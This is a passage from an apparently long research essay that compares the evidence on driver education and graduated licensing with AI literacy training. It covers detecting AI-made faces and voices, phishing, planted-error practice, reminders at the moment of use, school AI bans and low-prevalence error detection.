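| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5%, 67.6% | 58.0%, 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3%, 72.0% | 65.1%, 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8%, 77.3% | 70.0%, 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0%, 81.2% | 89.4%, 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1%, 75.7% | 82.0%, 93.9% |

Faces from newer generators were not necessarily harder to detect. Those from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often looked too perfect, which many people noticed without training. General training did not help with GPT-5's faces and made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion's. It also made people significantly more likely to reject real faces in the tests with StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. Specific training did not, so it seems to have improved people's ability to tell real faces from fake ones. Guo and colleagues' study had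 no untrained group, but practice alone probably explains little of the improvement, since Rehman's untrained group hardly improved between the two halves of its test.

Specific training is harder to use outside an experiment, because someone looking at a suspicious profile rarely knows which generator made the picture. Guo and colleagues tested 342 of the participants again five months later and found no significant loss of accuracy. This is much better evidence of lasting learning than most AI literacy studies provide, although the people who returned may have been more motivated. However, each person saw faces from the same generator as before, so the experiment shows that people can remember what they learned about one generator, but not that it helps them with a different one. Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list of faults to go out of date quickly.

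In Rehman's experiment, training helped with faces from only one of two types of generator. Accuracy on faces from the older type was 63 percent with training and 24 percent without. On faces from the newer type, it was 95 percent with training and 93 percent without, so there was little room for training to improve it.

### AI-made voices

Newer voice systems, too, are not always harder to detect. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that listeners correctly identified 61 to 66 percent of fakes from commercial systems and from those built like language models, but 75 to 77 percent of fakes from a traditional type of system and from flow-matching models, another recent type. Compared with an earlier study, accuracy on fake speech had barely changed (72.9 to 71.2 percent), but accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. As people heard more about voice cloning, they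 may have become more suspicious of recordings in general without getting better at detecting fakes.

Listeners in that study did improve with practice over successive rounds. Other teaching has helped less. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly, and concludes that people improve modestly after short lessons on what to listen for.

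Training against scam emails may not help people recognise scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged whether the voices in scam recordings were human or AI-made, and were right only 37.5 percent of the time. Those with earlier phishing education got an average of 9.6 out of 16 wrong, though the group is far too small to rule out a benefit. The task also didn't test whether people could recognise a scam, because all the recordings, human and AI-made, were of scams.

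### From clicks to losses

None of these experiments counted stolen money or compromised accounts. The phishing trials come closest to real conditions, because staff received the emails during ordinary work and did not know which ones were tests. People in the experiments on faces and voices knew they were looking for fakes, which removes much of the difficulty of spotting them in real life.

Even so, clicking on an email does not always lead to a loss. In Hydari's data, staff clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails, but entered their login details in only 3 percent of cases where the simulation asked for them. Some real attacks need only a click, but for the rest, the share of people who enter a password is a better measure. Reports of suspicious emails matter too, since one early report can let the security team protect everyone else. Training could therefore reduce losses without reducing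 clicks much.

The main click figures also do not measure whether training made staff ignore genuine emails. The effect in San Diego was so small that any harm from this was probably small too, but an employer that found a large fall in clicks would need to check that staff were still answering real requests.

Ho and colleagues mention one study that measured actual incidents. Across 7,089 organisations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer cybersecurity incidents. Incidents are much closer to real loss than clicks are, but organisations that train their staff more probably also spend more on other protection, so the training may not have caused the difference.

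Preventing some losses depends less on spotting a fake than on checking a request before acting on it. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* mentions a $25 million theft carried out through a deepfake video call. An employee who has to confirm every large payment by phoning a known number does not need to recognise a cloned voice or an invented face. A course could teach that habit in a few minutes, and the habit would not go out of date when new generators appeared.

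## Practice with feedback and limits on early use

Standard driver education has a poor record, but some other measures seem to have reduced crashes or near-crashes. Several are narrow training programs that show learners their own mistakes. Another, graduated licensing, works mainly by keeping beginners off the road for longer and away from the most dangerous driving conditions. Both approaches have counterparts for AI, but researchers have tested those much less.

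### Learning to spot hazards

In police reports of crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19, McKnight and McKnight found that the main failures were not looking around properly (43.6 percent), not paying attention (23 percent) and misjudging speed (20.8 percent). Lonero and Mayhew add that these crashes typically came from simple mistakes rather than extreme risk-taking. Poor handling was less often the problem, yet Williams and colleagues point out that standard courses spend most of their time on basic car handling.

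A computer program called Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) is designed to correct the most common of these failures. It shows nine traffic scenes as photographs from the driver's seat, and learners click wherever they would look. In one scene a hedge hides a crosswalk, and in another a bus blocks the view of a traffic light. If a learner misses the hazard twice, the program circles it and explains the danger. In a small earlier experiment on real roads, trained drivers looked at the hazards 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for untrained drivers.

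In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016) tested whether RAPT prevents crashes. They recruited 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed the road test. Six licensing offices alternated weekly between giving participants the whole program and giving them only its opening test. The teenagers had little chance to choose their group, and the two groups turned out to be similar, although assignment was not quite random. Unlike the DeKalb courses, the training could not put anyone on the road sooner, because all participants had already qualified for a licence.

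| Crashes per 100 drivers in the first year | Opening test only | RAPT |
|---|---|---|
| Males aged 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Males aged 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Males aged 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Females aged 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Females aged 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Females aged 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Across all participants, RAPT made no significant difference to crashes. Among males, it reduced them by an estimated 23.7 percent (p = 0.019). Among females, crashes were 10.7 percent higher with RAPT, which could easily be chance. A rough combination of the two estimates gives 11 percent fewer crashes, with an interval from 25 percent fewer to 6 percent more.

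The result for males is encouraging but not yet convincing. All of the benefit was among those aged 17 and 18, and nobody has explained why the same photographs would help young men but not young women. If the true effect is the same for both sexes, 11 percent is a better estimate than 24 percent. TRB's *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*, which describes a follow-up project, calls the effect on males unexpectedly large.

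It is also unclear whether RAPT worked as its designers intended. Trained participants spotted 2.0 of the nine hazards before the training and 6.8 afterwards. However, the final test used the same scenes as the lessons, and scores were unrelated to crashes. NHTSA cites other research in which new drivers who failed a hazard test crashed more over the following year. Such a test could identify risky drivers even if coaching them to pass it did not make them safer.

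RAPT is free online and takes 30 to 45 minutes, so even a 5 percent reduction in crashes would make it worthwhile. Larger trials should soon give better estimates. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023), one trial has a target of 8,000 students at a driving school in Washington State. It assigns each location to hazard training, attention training or a comparison course, tracks crashes for up to a year after licensing, and should finish in February 2027. The Delaware Department of Education's *Evaluation of a Co-Designed Implementation and Replication Study of Hazard Perception Training* (2026) describes another study, in high school driver education, with results due in December 2027.

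### An alarm for long glances

Epstein and colleagues' 2022 trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* tested an even narrower lesson on 152 drivers aged 16 to 19 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Teenagers with ADHD crash about twice as often as other teenagers, partly because they tend to look away from the road for too long, according to NIH's *Simulated driving program reduces crash risk for teens with ADHD*. The program, FOCAL+, taught drivers to take several short glances away from the road instead of one long one.

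Over five sessions, participants first searched for streets on a computer map that hid their view of the road. An alarm sounded if they kept the map open for more than three seconds, a limit later cut to two. They then drove in a simulator while counting symbols on the dashboard. Eye-tracking glasses set off an alarm whenever they looked away from the road for more than two seconds, and those who did badly repeated the drive until they improved. The control group had lessons on driver safety and did the same searches in the simulator without alarms, according to *New Driver Training Program Keeps Teens with ADHD Safer Behind the Wheel* from Cincinnati Children's. Because both groups practised, the trial comes close to isolating the effect of feedback.

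A month later, trained participants took an average of 16.5 long glances per simulated drive, compared with 28.1 for the control group. After six months the gap was almost unchanged. Cameras also recorded both groups in their own cars for a year, and the researchers examined events in which a car changed speed or direction abruptly. HCPLive reports that trained drivers were taking a long glance in 18.3 percent of these events, compared with 23.9 percent for the control group. They crashed or nearly crashed in 3.4 percent of them, compared with 5.6 percent, a ratio of 0.60 (interval 0.41 to 0.89). The NIH press release mistakenly says that training reduced long glances by 76 percent. The ratio was 0.76, so the reduction was 24 percent.

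This is the best evidence that practice with feedback can change how young people drive when no instructor is watching. The same habit improved in the simulator and on the road, and crashes and near-crashes also fell, whereas in DeKalb better skills did not lead to fewer crashes. However, crashes and near-crashes were counted per abrupt event rather than per person or per mile. If trained drivers had 65 percent more abrupt events than the control group, both groups would have had the same total. That seems unlikely, since trained drivers also kept a steadier lane position in the simulator, but the published percentages do not rule it out.

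The result may not apply to teenagers without ADHD, who have less of this problem. 2 Minute Medicine notes that the trial could not show whether the program would work for people with no previous driver training, or how much ADHD medication affected crashes. Cincinnati Children's now charges $500 for the five sessions, about the combined cost of the lessons, permit and licence in Ohio.

### Practice with parents

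Learners rarely crash while an adult supervises them, but their crash rate jumps as soon as they drive alone, according to O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues' *HazAPP* (2026). More supervised practice may help. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) used in-car recordings to follow teenagers from their learner's permits into independent driving. Those who had practised more had 30 percent fewer crashes and near-crashes, according to Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025). Practice may not explain all of this difference, because parents who supervise many hours may also be stricter about speeding or lending the car, and teenagers with their own car had more dangerous incidents than those who shared one.

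A trial with 458 participants aged 16 or 17 partly avoids this problem. *Can Adolescent Drivers' Motor Vehicle Crash Risk Be Reduced by Pre-Licensure Intervention?* reports that a programme to help parents direct practice reduced the risk of a police-reported crash by 20 percent (hazard ratio 0.80). The interval runs from 0.44 to 1.43, so the programme could have reduced the risk by more than half or increased it by 43 percent.

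The same study found a larger effect from a thorough on-road assessment with feedback before licensing. Adolescents who took it had less than half the crash risk of those who did not (hazard ratio 0.47, interval 0.24 to 0.91). Before statistical adjustment, the share who crashed was 5.4 percentage points lower, but the interval for that difference just includes zero (−0.3 to 10.7). Some participants were also assigned quasi-randomly. An assessment takes far less time than a course, so a much larger trial would be worthwhile.

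Ordinary practice may achieve less than an assessment because the parent helps with the driving. *Learning to Drive Safely* describes supervisors as co-drivers, who give directions and instructions but rarely teach teenagers how to judge a situation for themselves. A learner whose father always points out cyclists may never find out that they would have missed one. Supervised practice does not reduce teenagers' mobility, but it takes a lot of parents' time, and some teenagers have no adult who can provide it.

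### The Danish reform and courses on drivers' limits

After Denmark's 1986 driver education reform, crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers affected and 17 percent among older drivers, a fall of about 22 percent relative to the older drivers. *Effekten af ændringen i den danske køreuddannelse i 1986* (Carstensen, 1999) describes a new curriculum that made recognizing risk central, progressed from easier to harder exercises, and matched each classroom lesson with practice on the road.

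Carstensen also sent questionnaires to about 7,000 drivers who had trained before or after the reform. In roughly their first 18 months of driving, those trained under the new rules had significantly fewer crashes per kilometre, so the reduction did not come only from less driving. The earlier group had faced harder winters, but the later group's crash rate was still about 15 percent lower when Carstensen left out crashes on slippery roads. After the first 18 months there was no difference between the groups.

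Teaching seems to have contributed. Carstensen checked whether learners had an instructor who followed a plan, had driven on a motorway and in the dark, and had not spent most of their first lesson on the road in a city centre. In the earlier group, 20 percent met all these conditions, compared with 52 percent in the later group. Drivers who met them had fewer crashes with other vehicles, and once Carstensen allowed for this, the remaining difference between the groups was not significant. However, learners who found a more systematic instructor may have been more careful to begin with.

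Single-vehicle crashes did not fall. Many such crashes result from driving too fast, so the course may have taught people to deal with other traffic but done little to slow them down on an empty road. The later group rated their own driving slightly higher, especially their caution and attentiveness. Drivers who rated their caution highly had fewer crashes with other vehicles, while those who rated their technical skill highly had more. Confidence in one's own caution may therefore be harmless or even useful.

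Some courses in Finland and Sweden have taught drivers about their own limits. Finland used to require a second stage of training after new drivers had driven alone for a short time, when they had some mistakes of their own to discuss. Lonero and Mayhew report that second-stage courses in Finland and elsewhere have shown some safety benefits, but in only a few evaluations. In Sweden, learners who took Gregersen's half-hour lesson on the limits of emergency braking were less confident than learners who practiced to improve their skill, and no less skilled. The lesson is promising and probably better than conventional skid training, but this result is not evidence that it reduces crashes.

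### How graduated licensing works

Graduated licensing lets teenagers start driving in the conditions where crashes are least likely. Under California's rules at the time of the RAPT study, they could get a learner's permit at 15½ and had to drive with a supervisor for at least six months. They could then drive alone on a provisional licence, with limits on night driving and passengers for the first 12 months and full privileges after that. Anyone who waited until 18 could skip these stages.

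*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies of graduated licensing and found 19 percent fewer crashes (ratio 0.81, interval 0.75 to 0.88), but rated this evidence as low quality. A larger review from 2011, summarised in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, covered 34 studies in four countries and also found fewer teenage crashes, but none of the studies was a randomised trial. The evidence for graduated licensing therefore comes from weaker study designs than the evidence against driver education. However, it is more consistent and less prone to volunteer bias, because a licensing law applies to everyone of a certain age.

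Most of the benefit of graduated licensing probably comes from less driving. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence* says that it works mainly by delaying licences and restricting opportunities to crash, and Walshe and colleagues also link its gains to reduced exposure. If teenagers who would have got a licence on their 16th birthday wait four and a half months longer, they lose 19 percent of their licensed time before 18. That alone could reduce crashes in this age group by 19 percent, even if nobody drove any better. The published estimates do not separate the effect of the delay from that of the limits on night driving and passengers, or from any benefit of the extra practice.

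These reductions in harm are real, but teenagers lose mobility as a result. A limit on night driving is a good example of a targeted restriction because it prevents some of the riskiest driving but still allows most trips. Beginners lose less mobility than they would under a complete ban, and they can still learn from those trips.

### Crashes at 18

Graduated licensing may only delay some crashes. Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states in *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (2011). The strongest programmes were associated with about 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, but graduated licensing was also associated with about 12 percent more among 18-year-olds. Across ages 16 to 19, the difference was small and not statistically significant. An evaluation that only followed drivers to age 17 would have missed the increase.

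There are at least two plausible explanations. Teenagers who start later have less experience at 18, and some wait until 18 to avoid the rules. In Ohio, people who got their licence at 18 crashed more than any other group under 25, which is consistent with the second explanation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2017) also found a high rate of injury crashes in the first year among people who started at 18, but cautioned that nobody knows how well graduated licensing would work for older beginners.

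Other evidence is more favourable. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* cites Kaafarani and colleagues' study of one 2007 law. Total crashes fell by 37 percent among drivers aged 16 and 17, 25 percent among those aged 18 to 20, and 15 percent among those aged 25 to 29. The law did not directly affect the oldest group. Relative to that group, crashes fell by about 26 percent among the youngest drivers and 12 percent among those aged 18 to 20. The shift may therefore depend on the law, or affect fatal crashes more than minor ones.

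Extending the rules to older beginners removes the incentive to delay driving to avoid them, but it also burdens adults who may need to drive to work. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) reports that Australian rules typically apply to everyone who starts before 25. Since 2007, Queensland has required 100 hours of supervised driving and restricted provisional drivers' night-time passengers, phone use and use of powerful cars.

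### Practice on planted errors

The nearest AI equivalent of the glance alarm is practice on planted errors. The idea goes back at least to *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), a laboratory experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Some still followed wrong advice, and the experiment had too few participants to show whether they did so less often than the others.

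An employer could adapt this to chatbots quite easily. Trainees would review AI answers from their own field, some with errors that the trainer has verified or inserted. They would decide whether to accept each answer, then immediately learn which errors they had missed and which correct answers they had rejected. Feedback on both kinds of mistake should discourage blanket distrust.

Trainees need to see plenty of errors, but if half the answers are wrong in training and one in 50 is wrong at work, they may leave far too suspicious. One solution is to start with many errors and then make them rarer, so that trainees practise staying alert when nearly everything is right. Another is to tell them that the exercise contains more errors than they will see at work.

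Reviewing 50 answers at five minutes each would take a trainee just over four hours, much longer than most of the AI lessons that researchers have tested. A trainer would also have to prepare convincing errors and replace them as models improve. Planting errors in real work would test people more realistically, but somebody would have to remove every one before it reached a client or patient. The physician trials in Pakistan used planted errors to measure performance rather than to teach. No published trial seems to have trained staff on planted errors and then counted the mistakes in their later work.

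### Reminders and pauses at the moment of use

People forget lessons, so software designers have tried prompting them to take care while they read an AI answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such measures in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They could earn a bonus for correct answers.

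One group saw the advice unaltered, and another saw it with a disclaimer about relying on it. For a third group, the software highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The fourth got guidance without a direct answer and had to work out the conclusion themselves.

The measures reduced over-reliance but mostly made people reject good advice as well. Only the disclaimer led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer helped people stick to their own answer when they should, but it made them significantly slower. Highlighting had the least effect. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice, so a measure that slows people down may not improve their judgment of when to be careful.

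These results come from a narrow test, with two questions of each kind per person. Everyone also had to answer alone before seeing the advice, and this forced pause may have reduced over-reliance in all four groups. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the pause protects people, and a disclaimer might have a different effect on someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question.

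The traffic light that helped physicians in Pakistan used other models to rate each recommendation as a whole, whereas Bo's highlighting marked individual words. This difference is useful because a model's uncertainty about which word to use can be high in a true statement and low in a false one.

Whether a pause is worth the time depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a pause takes 30 seconds, 2 percent of answers are wrong, and people would miss every error without a pause but catch a quarter of them with one. Catching one error then takes 200 pauses, or 100 minutes. That is worthwhile before a payment or a prescription, but not for most emails. If models become ten times as reliable, catching one error will take 1,000 minutes. Pauses therefore make most sense for particular high-stakes actions, and users will probably learn to click through them if they appear on everything.

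### Staged access to AI

An employer could also copy graduated licensing by starting new users on tasks where errors do little harm or are easy to spot. They might use AI to summarize documents they have already read, then to write drafts that a colleague reviews, and only later to prepare advice that goes straight to clients. To move up a stage, they could take a test in which they have to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

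Staged access by task might have worked well for the consultants at BCG. GPT-4 improved their work on the shoe tasks but led more of them to get the business problem wrong. A firm that allowed GPT-4 only for the shoe tasks would have kept the gain and avoided the loss. But it would have had to know in advance which tasks GPT-4 would help with, and the researchers found that out only by testing. The firm would also need to keep testing and relax its rules as models improved.

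Restricting access to AI can do harm when it helps a lot. Physicians in Pakistan did far better at diagnosis with a language model than without one. A hospital that made newly trained physicians wait six months for access could prevent some mistakes caused by AI but allow many more that physicians make without it. It would be better to give them access immediately and require a second opinion for the riskiest decisions.

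Graduated licensing also relies on drivers becoming safer with experience. Lonero and Mayhew note that crash risk falls quickly over the first few months and few hundred miles. Nobody has established a similar pattern for AI users, and some may become less careful over time, as some of Vicente and Matute's participants seem to have done. If that is typical, limits that expire after a fixed time would end just as users were becoming careless. There appear to be no published trials of staged access that could settle this.

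### Bans in schools

Schools are already limiting access by age. Education Week reported that the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

Such bans limit exposure, but nobody yet knows what effect these two will have. They should reduce AI use in class, but a district has little control over what students do on their phones at home. Graduated licensing restricts driving alone and encourages driving with an adult. A school ban could do the reverse, by removing the use that a teacher can supervise while unsupervised use continues. It would also rule out workshops like the French one, where pupils practised on a chatbot and discussed its flawed answers.

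Limiting early AI use also has different potential benefits from keeping 16-year-olds off the road. A younger child may be more likely to believe a false answer, and a student may learn more from writing an essay without AI. But some students will lose a tool that can explain a topic as many times as they need, which may matter most to those whose families cannot afford a tutor. A district could measure both the benefits and the harms by tracking what students learn, how much they use AI at home and how well they judge its answers.

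A study of New York's ban should keep tracking students after the ban no longer applies to them. They will reach high school at about 14, and some will then be using AI in class for the first time. The ban will have prevented some harm if they are mature enough by then to make fewer mistakes than they would have made at 12, but it will only have delayed the harm if they make the same ones.

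## How far the comparison with driving holds

The record of driver education is evidence about AI training only if the two are alike in the ways that mattered on the road. The argument from one to the other has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard driver education raised knowledge and skill without measurably reducing crashes.
2. It failed because learners made little use of what they knew once they drove alone, because courses put some of them on the road sooner, and because some lessons made them overconfident.
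3. The same causes operate when people learn to use AI.
4. Therefore, nobody should presume that AI literacy training reduces harm.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has the best support. The randomised trials did not find that driver education reduced crashes, and Williams and colleagues list five international reviews from 1996 to 2002 that all found little evidence that graduates crash less. Some studies contradict the premise, including those from Nebraska, Ohio and Denmark, and NHTSA cites a more recent evaluation in Oregon that linked driver education with fewer crashes. The premise also covers only standard courses. Narrower lessons, like the glance training for teenagers with ADHD, may do better.

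The second premise is more speculative, because the trials measured whether crashes fell, not why. Williams and colleagues argue that a short course can do little about the attitudes, motives and friends that shape how teenagers drive, and that school courses on alcohol, drugs and tobacco have largely failed for similar reasons. They also cite a 1982 study in which racing drivers had worse crash records than ordinary drivers, after adjustment for age, sex and mileage. Skill was evidently not enough to prevent those crashes, though the study does not show that skill causes crashes, because racing probably attracts people who like risk.

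A rival explanation is that the courses spent too much time on car handling and too little on spotting hazards. If that is why they failed, AI courses with better content could succeed. The DeKalb trial is some evidence against this, because its designers chose the content for its importance to safety and had 70 hours to teach it.

The third premise is the weakest. AI training can increase use, as it did among law students and Pakistani judges, but extra use adds harm only if it is riskier than the unaided work it replaces. The evidence that training makes AI users overconfident is only suggestive. The comparison also holds less well for the weak transfer of training to behaviour, because an employer can require staff to look up every citation and then check that they did, while new teenage drivers often drive unsupervised.

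However, deadlines may tempt office workers to skip checks, much as friends tempt teenagers to speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who worked with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A course that makes people keener on AI could therefore make them less likely to correct it. Employers also can't enforce checks on people who use AI at home.

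Transfer probably depends on how many steps people must complete to apply a lesson. To benefit from a general lesson on hallucination, a user has to remember it, suspect a particular answer, take the time to check, find the error and correct it. If each step succeeds 70 percent of the time, all five succeed only 17 percent of the time. A rule to phone a known number before making a large payment has about two steps, remembering and phoning, and at the same rate both would succeed 49 percent of the time.

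### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Governments and employers should test AI literacy training before relying on it for safety, because weak transfer, extra use of AI and overconfidence could plausibly cancel its benefit. No trial has shown that they do, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that the training does not work.

The modest conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with driving, because nobody has shown that AI literacy training reduces harm. Driver education is still a useful warning that a course can look promising without preventing harm.

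Employers can't run a trial before giving every piece of safety advice, and cheap, direct advice, such as telling staff not to paste patient records into a public chatbot, doesn't need one. A trial matters more when an organisation is about to spend heavily on a course, or to drop another safeguard because staff have taken the course. The modest conclusion is also no reason to stop teaching people to use AI, since a course can be worthwhile if it improves their work.

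### Lessons that expire

A teenager who learns that a hedge can hide a pedestrian can use that lesson for life, but a lesson about AI may be out of date once the next model is released. In one experiment, training on the faults of five image generators made people worse at judging faces from one of them.

Suppose a course costs an employer $200 per person in staff time and prevents $20 of harm per person each month. It pays for itself after ten months. If its lessons apply only to the current model and the employer changes models after six months, it prevents $120 of harm per person.

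Outdated beliefs about error rates can do harm too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts by looking up lines in companies' financial statements, one at a time. The reviewer missed no errors when the experimenters told it the true error rate, 30 percent, but when they told it the rate was 3 percent, it made about seven fewer lookups and missed 22.5 percent of the errors. People may respond differently, but anyone who believes that errors are rare has less reason to look for them. An employee who learned on a reliable model could check too little when using a less reliable one. If models improve, an old warning may lead people to waste time on checks or reject right answers.

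Even an up-to-date error rate isn't enough for people to decide how much of an AI system's work to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's.

Driving is starting to have this problem too. According to *Is a flick-through enough?*, many driver assistance functions differ between brands and models, so what a driver learns in one car may be wrong in another.

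Course content goes out of date, which is also a problem for the modest conclusion, because a course may no longer be taught by the time a two-year trial of it ends. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing habits that should stay useful when AI models change, such as opening a cited source.

### Errors that become rare

As AI systems improve, their errors become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. Outside the laboratory, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

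Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals showed the same pattern as novices. If people check AI answers in the same way, they would miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer, even if a course could make them better at telling errors from correct answers. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because small studies tended to report bigger effects. Noticing a false sentence is also a different task from spotting a knife, so the results may not carry over fully.

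Wandering attention may also cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. This may be compatible with the other finding, because someone who isn't paying attention reports few targets, whether or not they are present, and so appears to require more evidence. If lapses are the main problem, shorter shifts may help more than more lessons would.

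These findings complicate the idea of training people on planted errors. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A trainer who gradually makes errors rarer while marking every answer could therefore teach trainees to stop looking. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried improved detection. That remedy inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long periods of rare targets without feedback. It also caused more false alarms, which for an AI user would mean rejecting more correct answers.

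*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that drivers, too, are more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare. But hazards on a given road stay about as common from year to year, while a new AI model may make far fewer errors than the old one.

Rarer errors are still good news overall, even though people get worse at catching them. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong and people miss 10 percent of the errors, 50 get through. If only 20 are wrong and people miss 40 percent, eight get through, which is 84 percent fewer. The danger is that people will respond to the lower error rate by giving AI more work, or work in which a mistake does more damage.

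### Harm that nobody notices

A driver who hits another car knows at once, and the police and an insurer often find out too, whereas someone who accepts a false figure from a chatbot may never learn of the mistake. Experience may therefore do less to make AI users careful than it does for new drivers. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom recalled that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist. The user said this "snapped me out of it", but the false citation could have that effect only because the user discovered it.

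Records of harm also omit falsehoods that nobody noticed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* used three language models to classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found a growing number that involved over-reliance. That number can also grow because more people use AI or report its failures.

An employer that copied the DeKalb trial too closely could be badly misled. Suppose it randomly assigns half of its staff to a course and counts the AI errors found in each group's work over the following year. The numbers in the table are invented.

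| | No course | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 200 | 150 |
| Share that later come to light | 10% | 20% |
| Errors counted | 20 | 30 |

The course reduced accepted errors by a quarter, but the employer would conclude that it had increased them by half, because trained staff were better at recognising mistakes, including their own earlier ones, and so reported more of them. This was less of a concern in the DeKalb trial, because a driving course is unlikely to change how often crashes reach the official records.

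### Supervising automated cars and AI agents

Supervising an AI agent is more like driving a partly automated car than an ordinary one. The partly automated car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

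*Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Roberts and Ebadi, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 36 drivers to three kinds of training. One group practised on a computer with 14 traffic scenes, half of which required them to take over from the automation, and had their mistakes explained immediately. Another read the relevant parts of a car manual and took a quiz. The third learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors. In a driving simulator, the practice group never took over needlessly, and it took over successfully in 91.7 percent of the situations that required it, compared with 27 percent for the manual group and 23.7 percent for the third group.

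This is a much better result than DeKalb's, and it suggests that practice works where reading does not. But drivers took the test straight after training, in situations much like those they had practised. Most of the test scenes also required a takeover, whereas a driver on the road may go months without needing to take over. *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program* (Roberts, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) adds that practice improved drivers' trust in the automation, which could make them complacent if the car then performed well for months.

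Other studies suggest that reading a manual is not enough. In *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018), people who trained in a simulator or with a virtual reality headset responded faster to requests to take over than people who had used the manual. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* found that drivers who had read the manual still reacted more slowly to a malfunction than people driving without automation.

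Knowledge may still be useful. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* cites a simulator study in which drivers who understood cruise control better responded faster when it failed to detect an object, although they may have been more careful drivers anyway. But *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* concludes from interviews with Tesla users that understanding a system's limits does not guarantee safe use. It suggests cars may need to enforce safe use, for example by temporarily disabling the system after misuse.

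Drivers seem willing to take interactive lessons. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most drivers learn about these systems by trial and error. When researchers offered short interactive lessons during a drive, more than 80 percent of participants completed most or all of them. The researchers did not test whether the lessons made anyone safer.

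The effects of training also have to last through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019) describes 60 drivers who monitored a simulated automated car and became worse at detecting hazards over time. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people made five simulated journeys. The car worked perfectly for one group until the last journey, and asked drivers in the other group to take over five times per journey. Near the end of the last journey, without warning, the car failed to slow down or change lanes for a construction barrier.

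| | No earlier takeover requests | Earlier takeover requests |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Average trust in the car, out of 5 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| Reacted only after passing the speed limit sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

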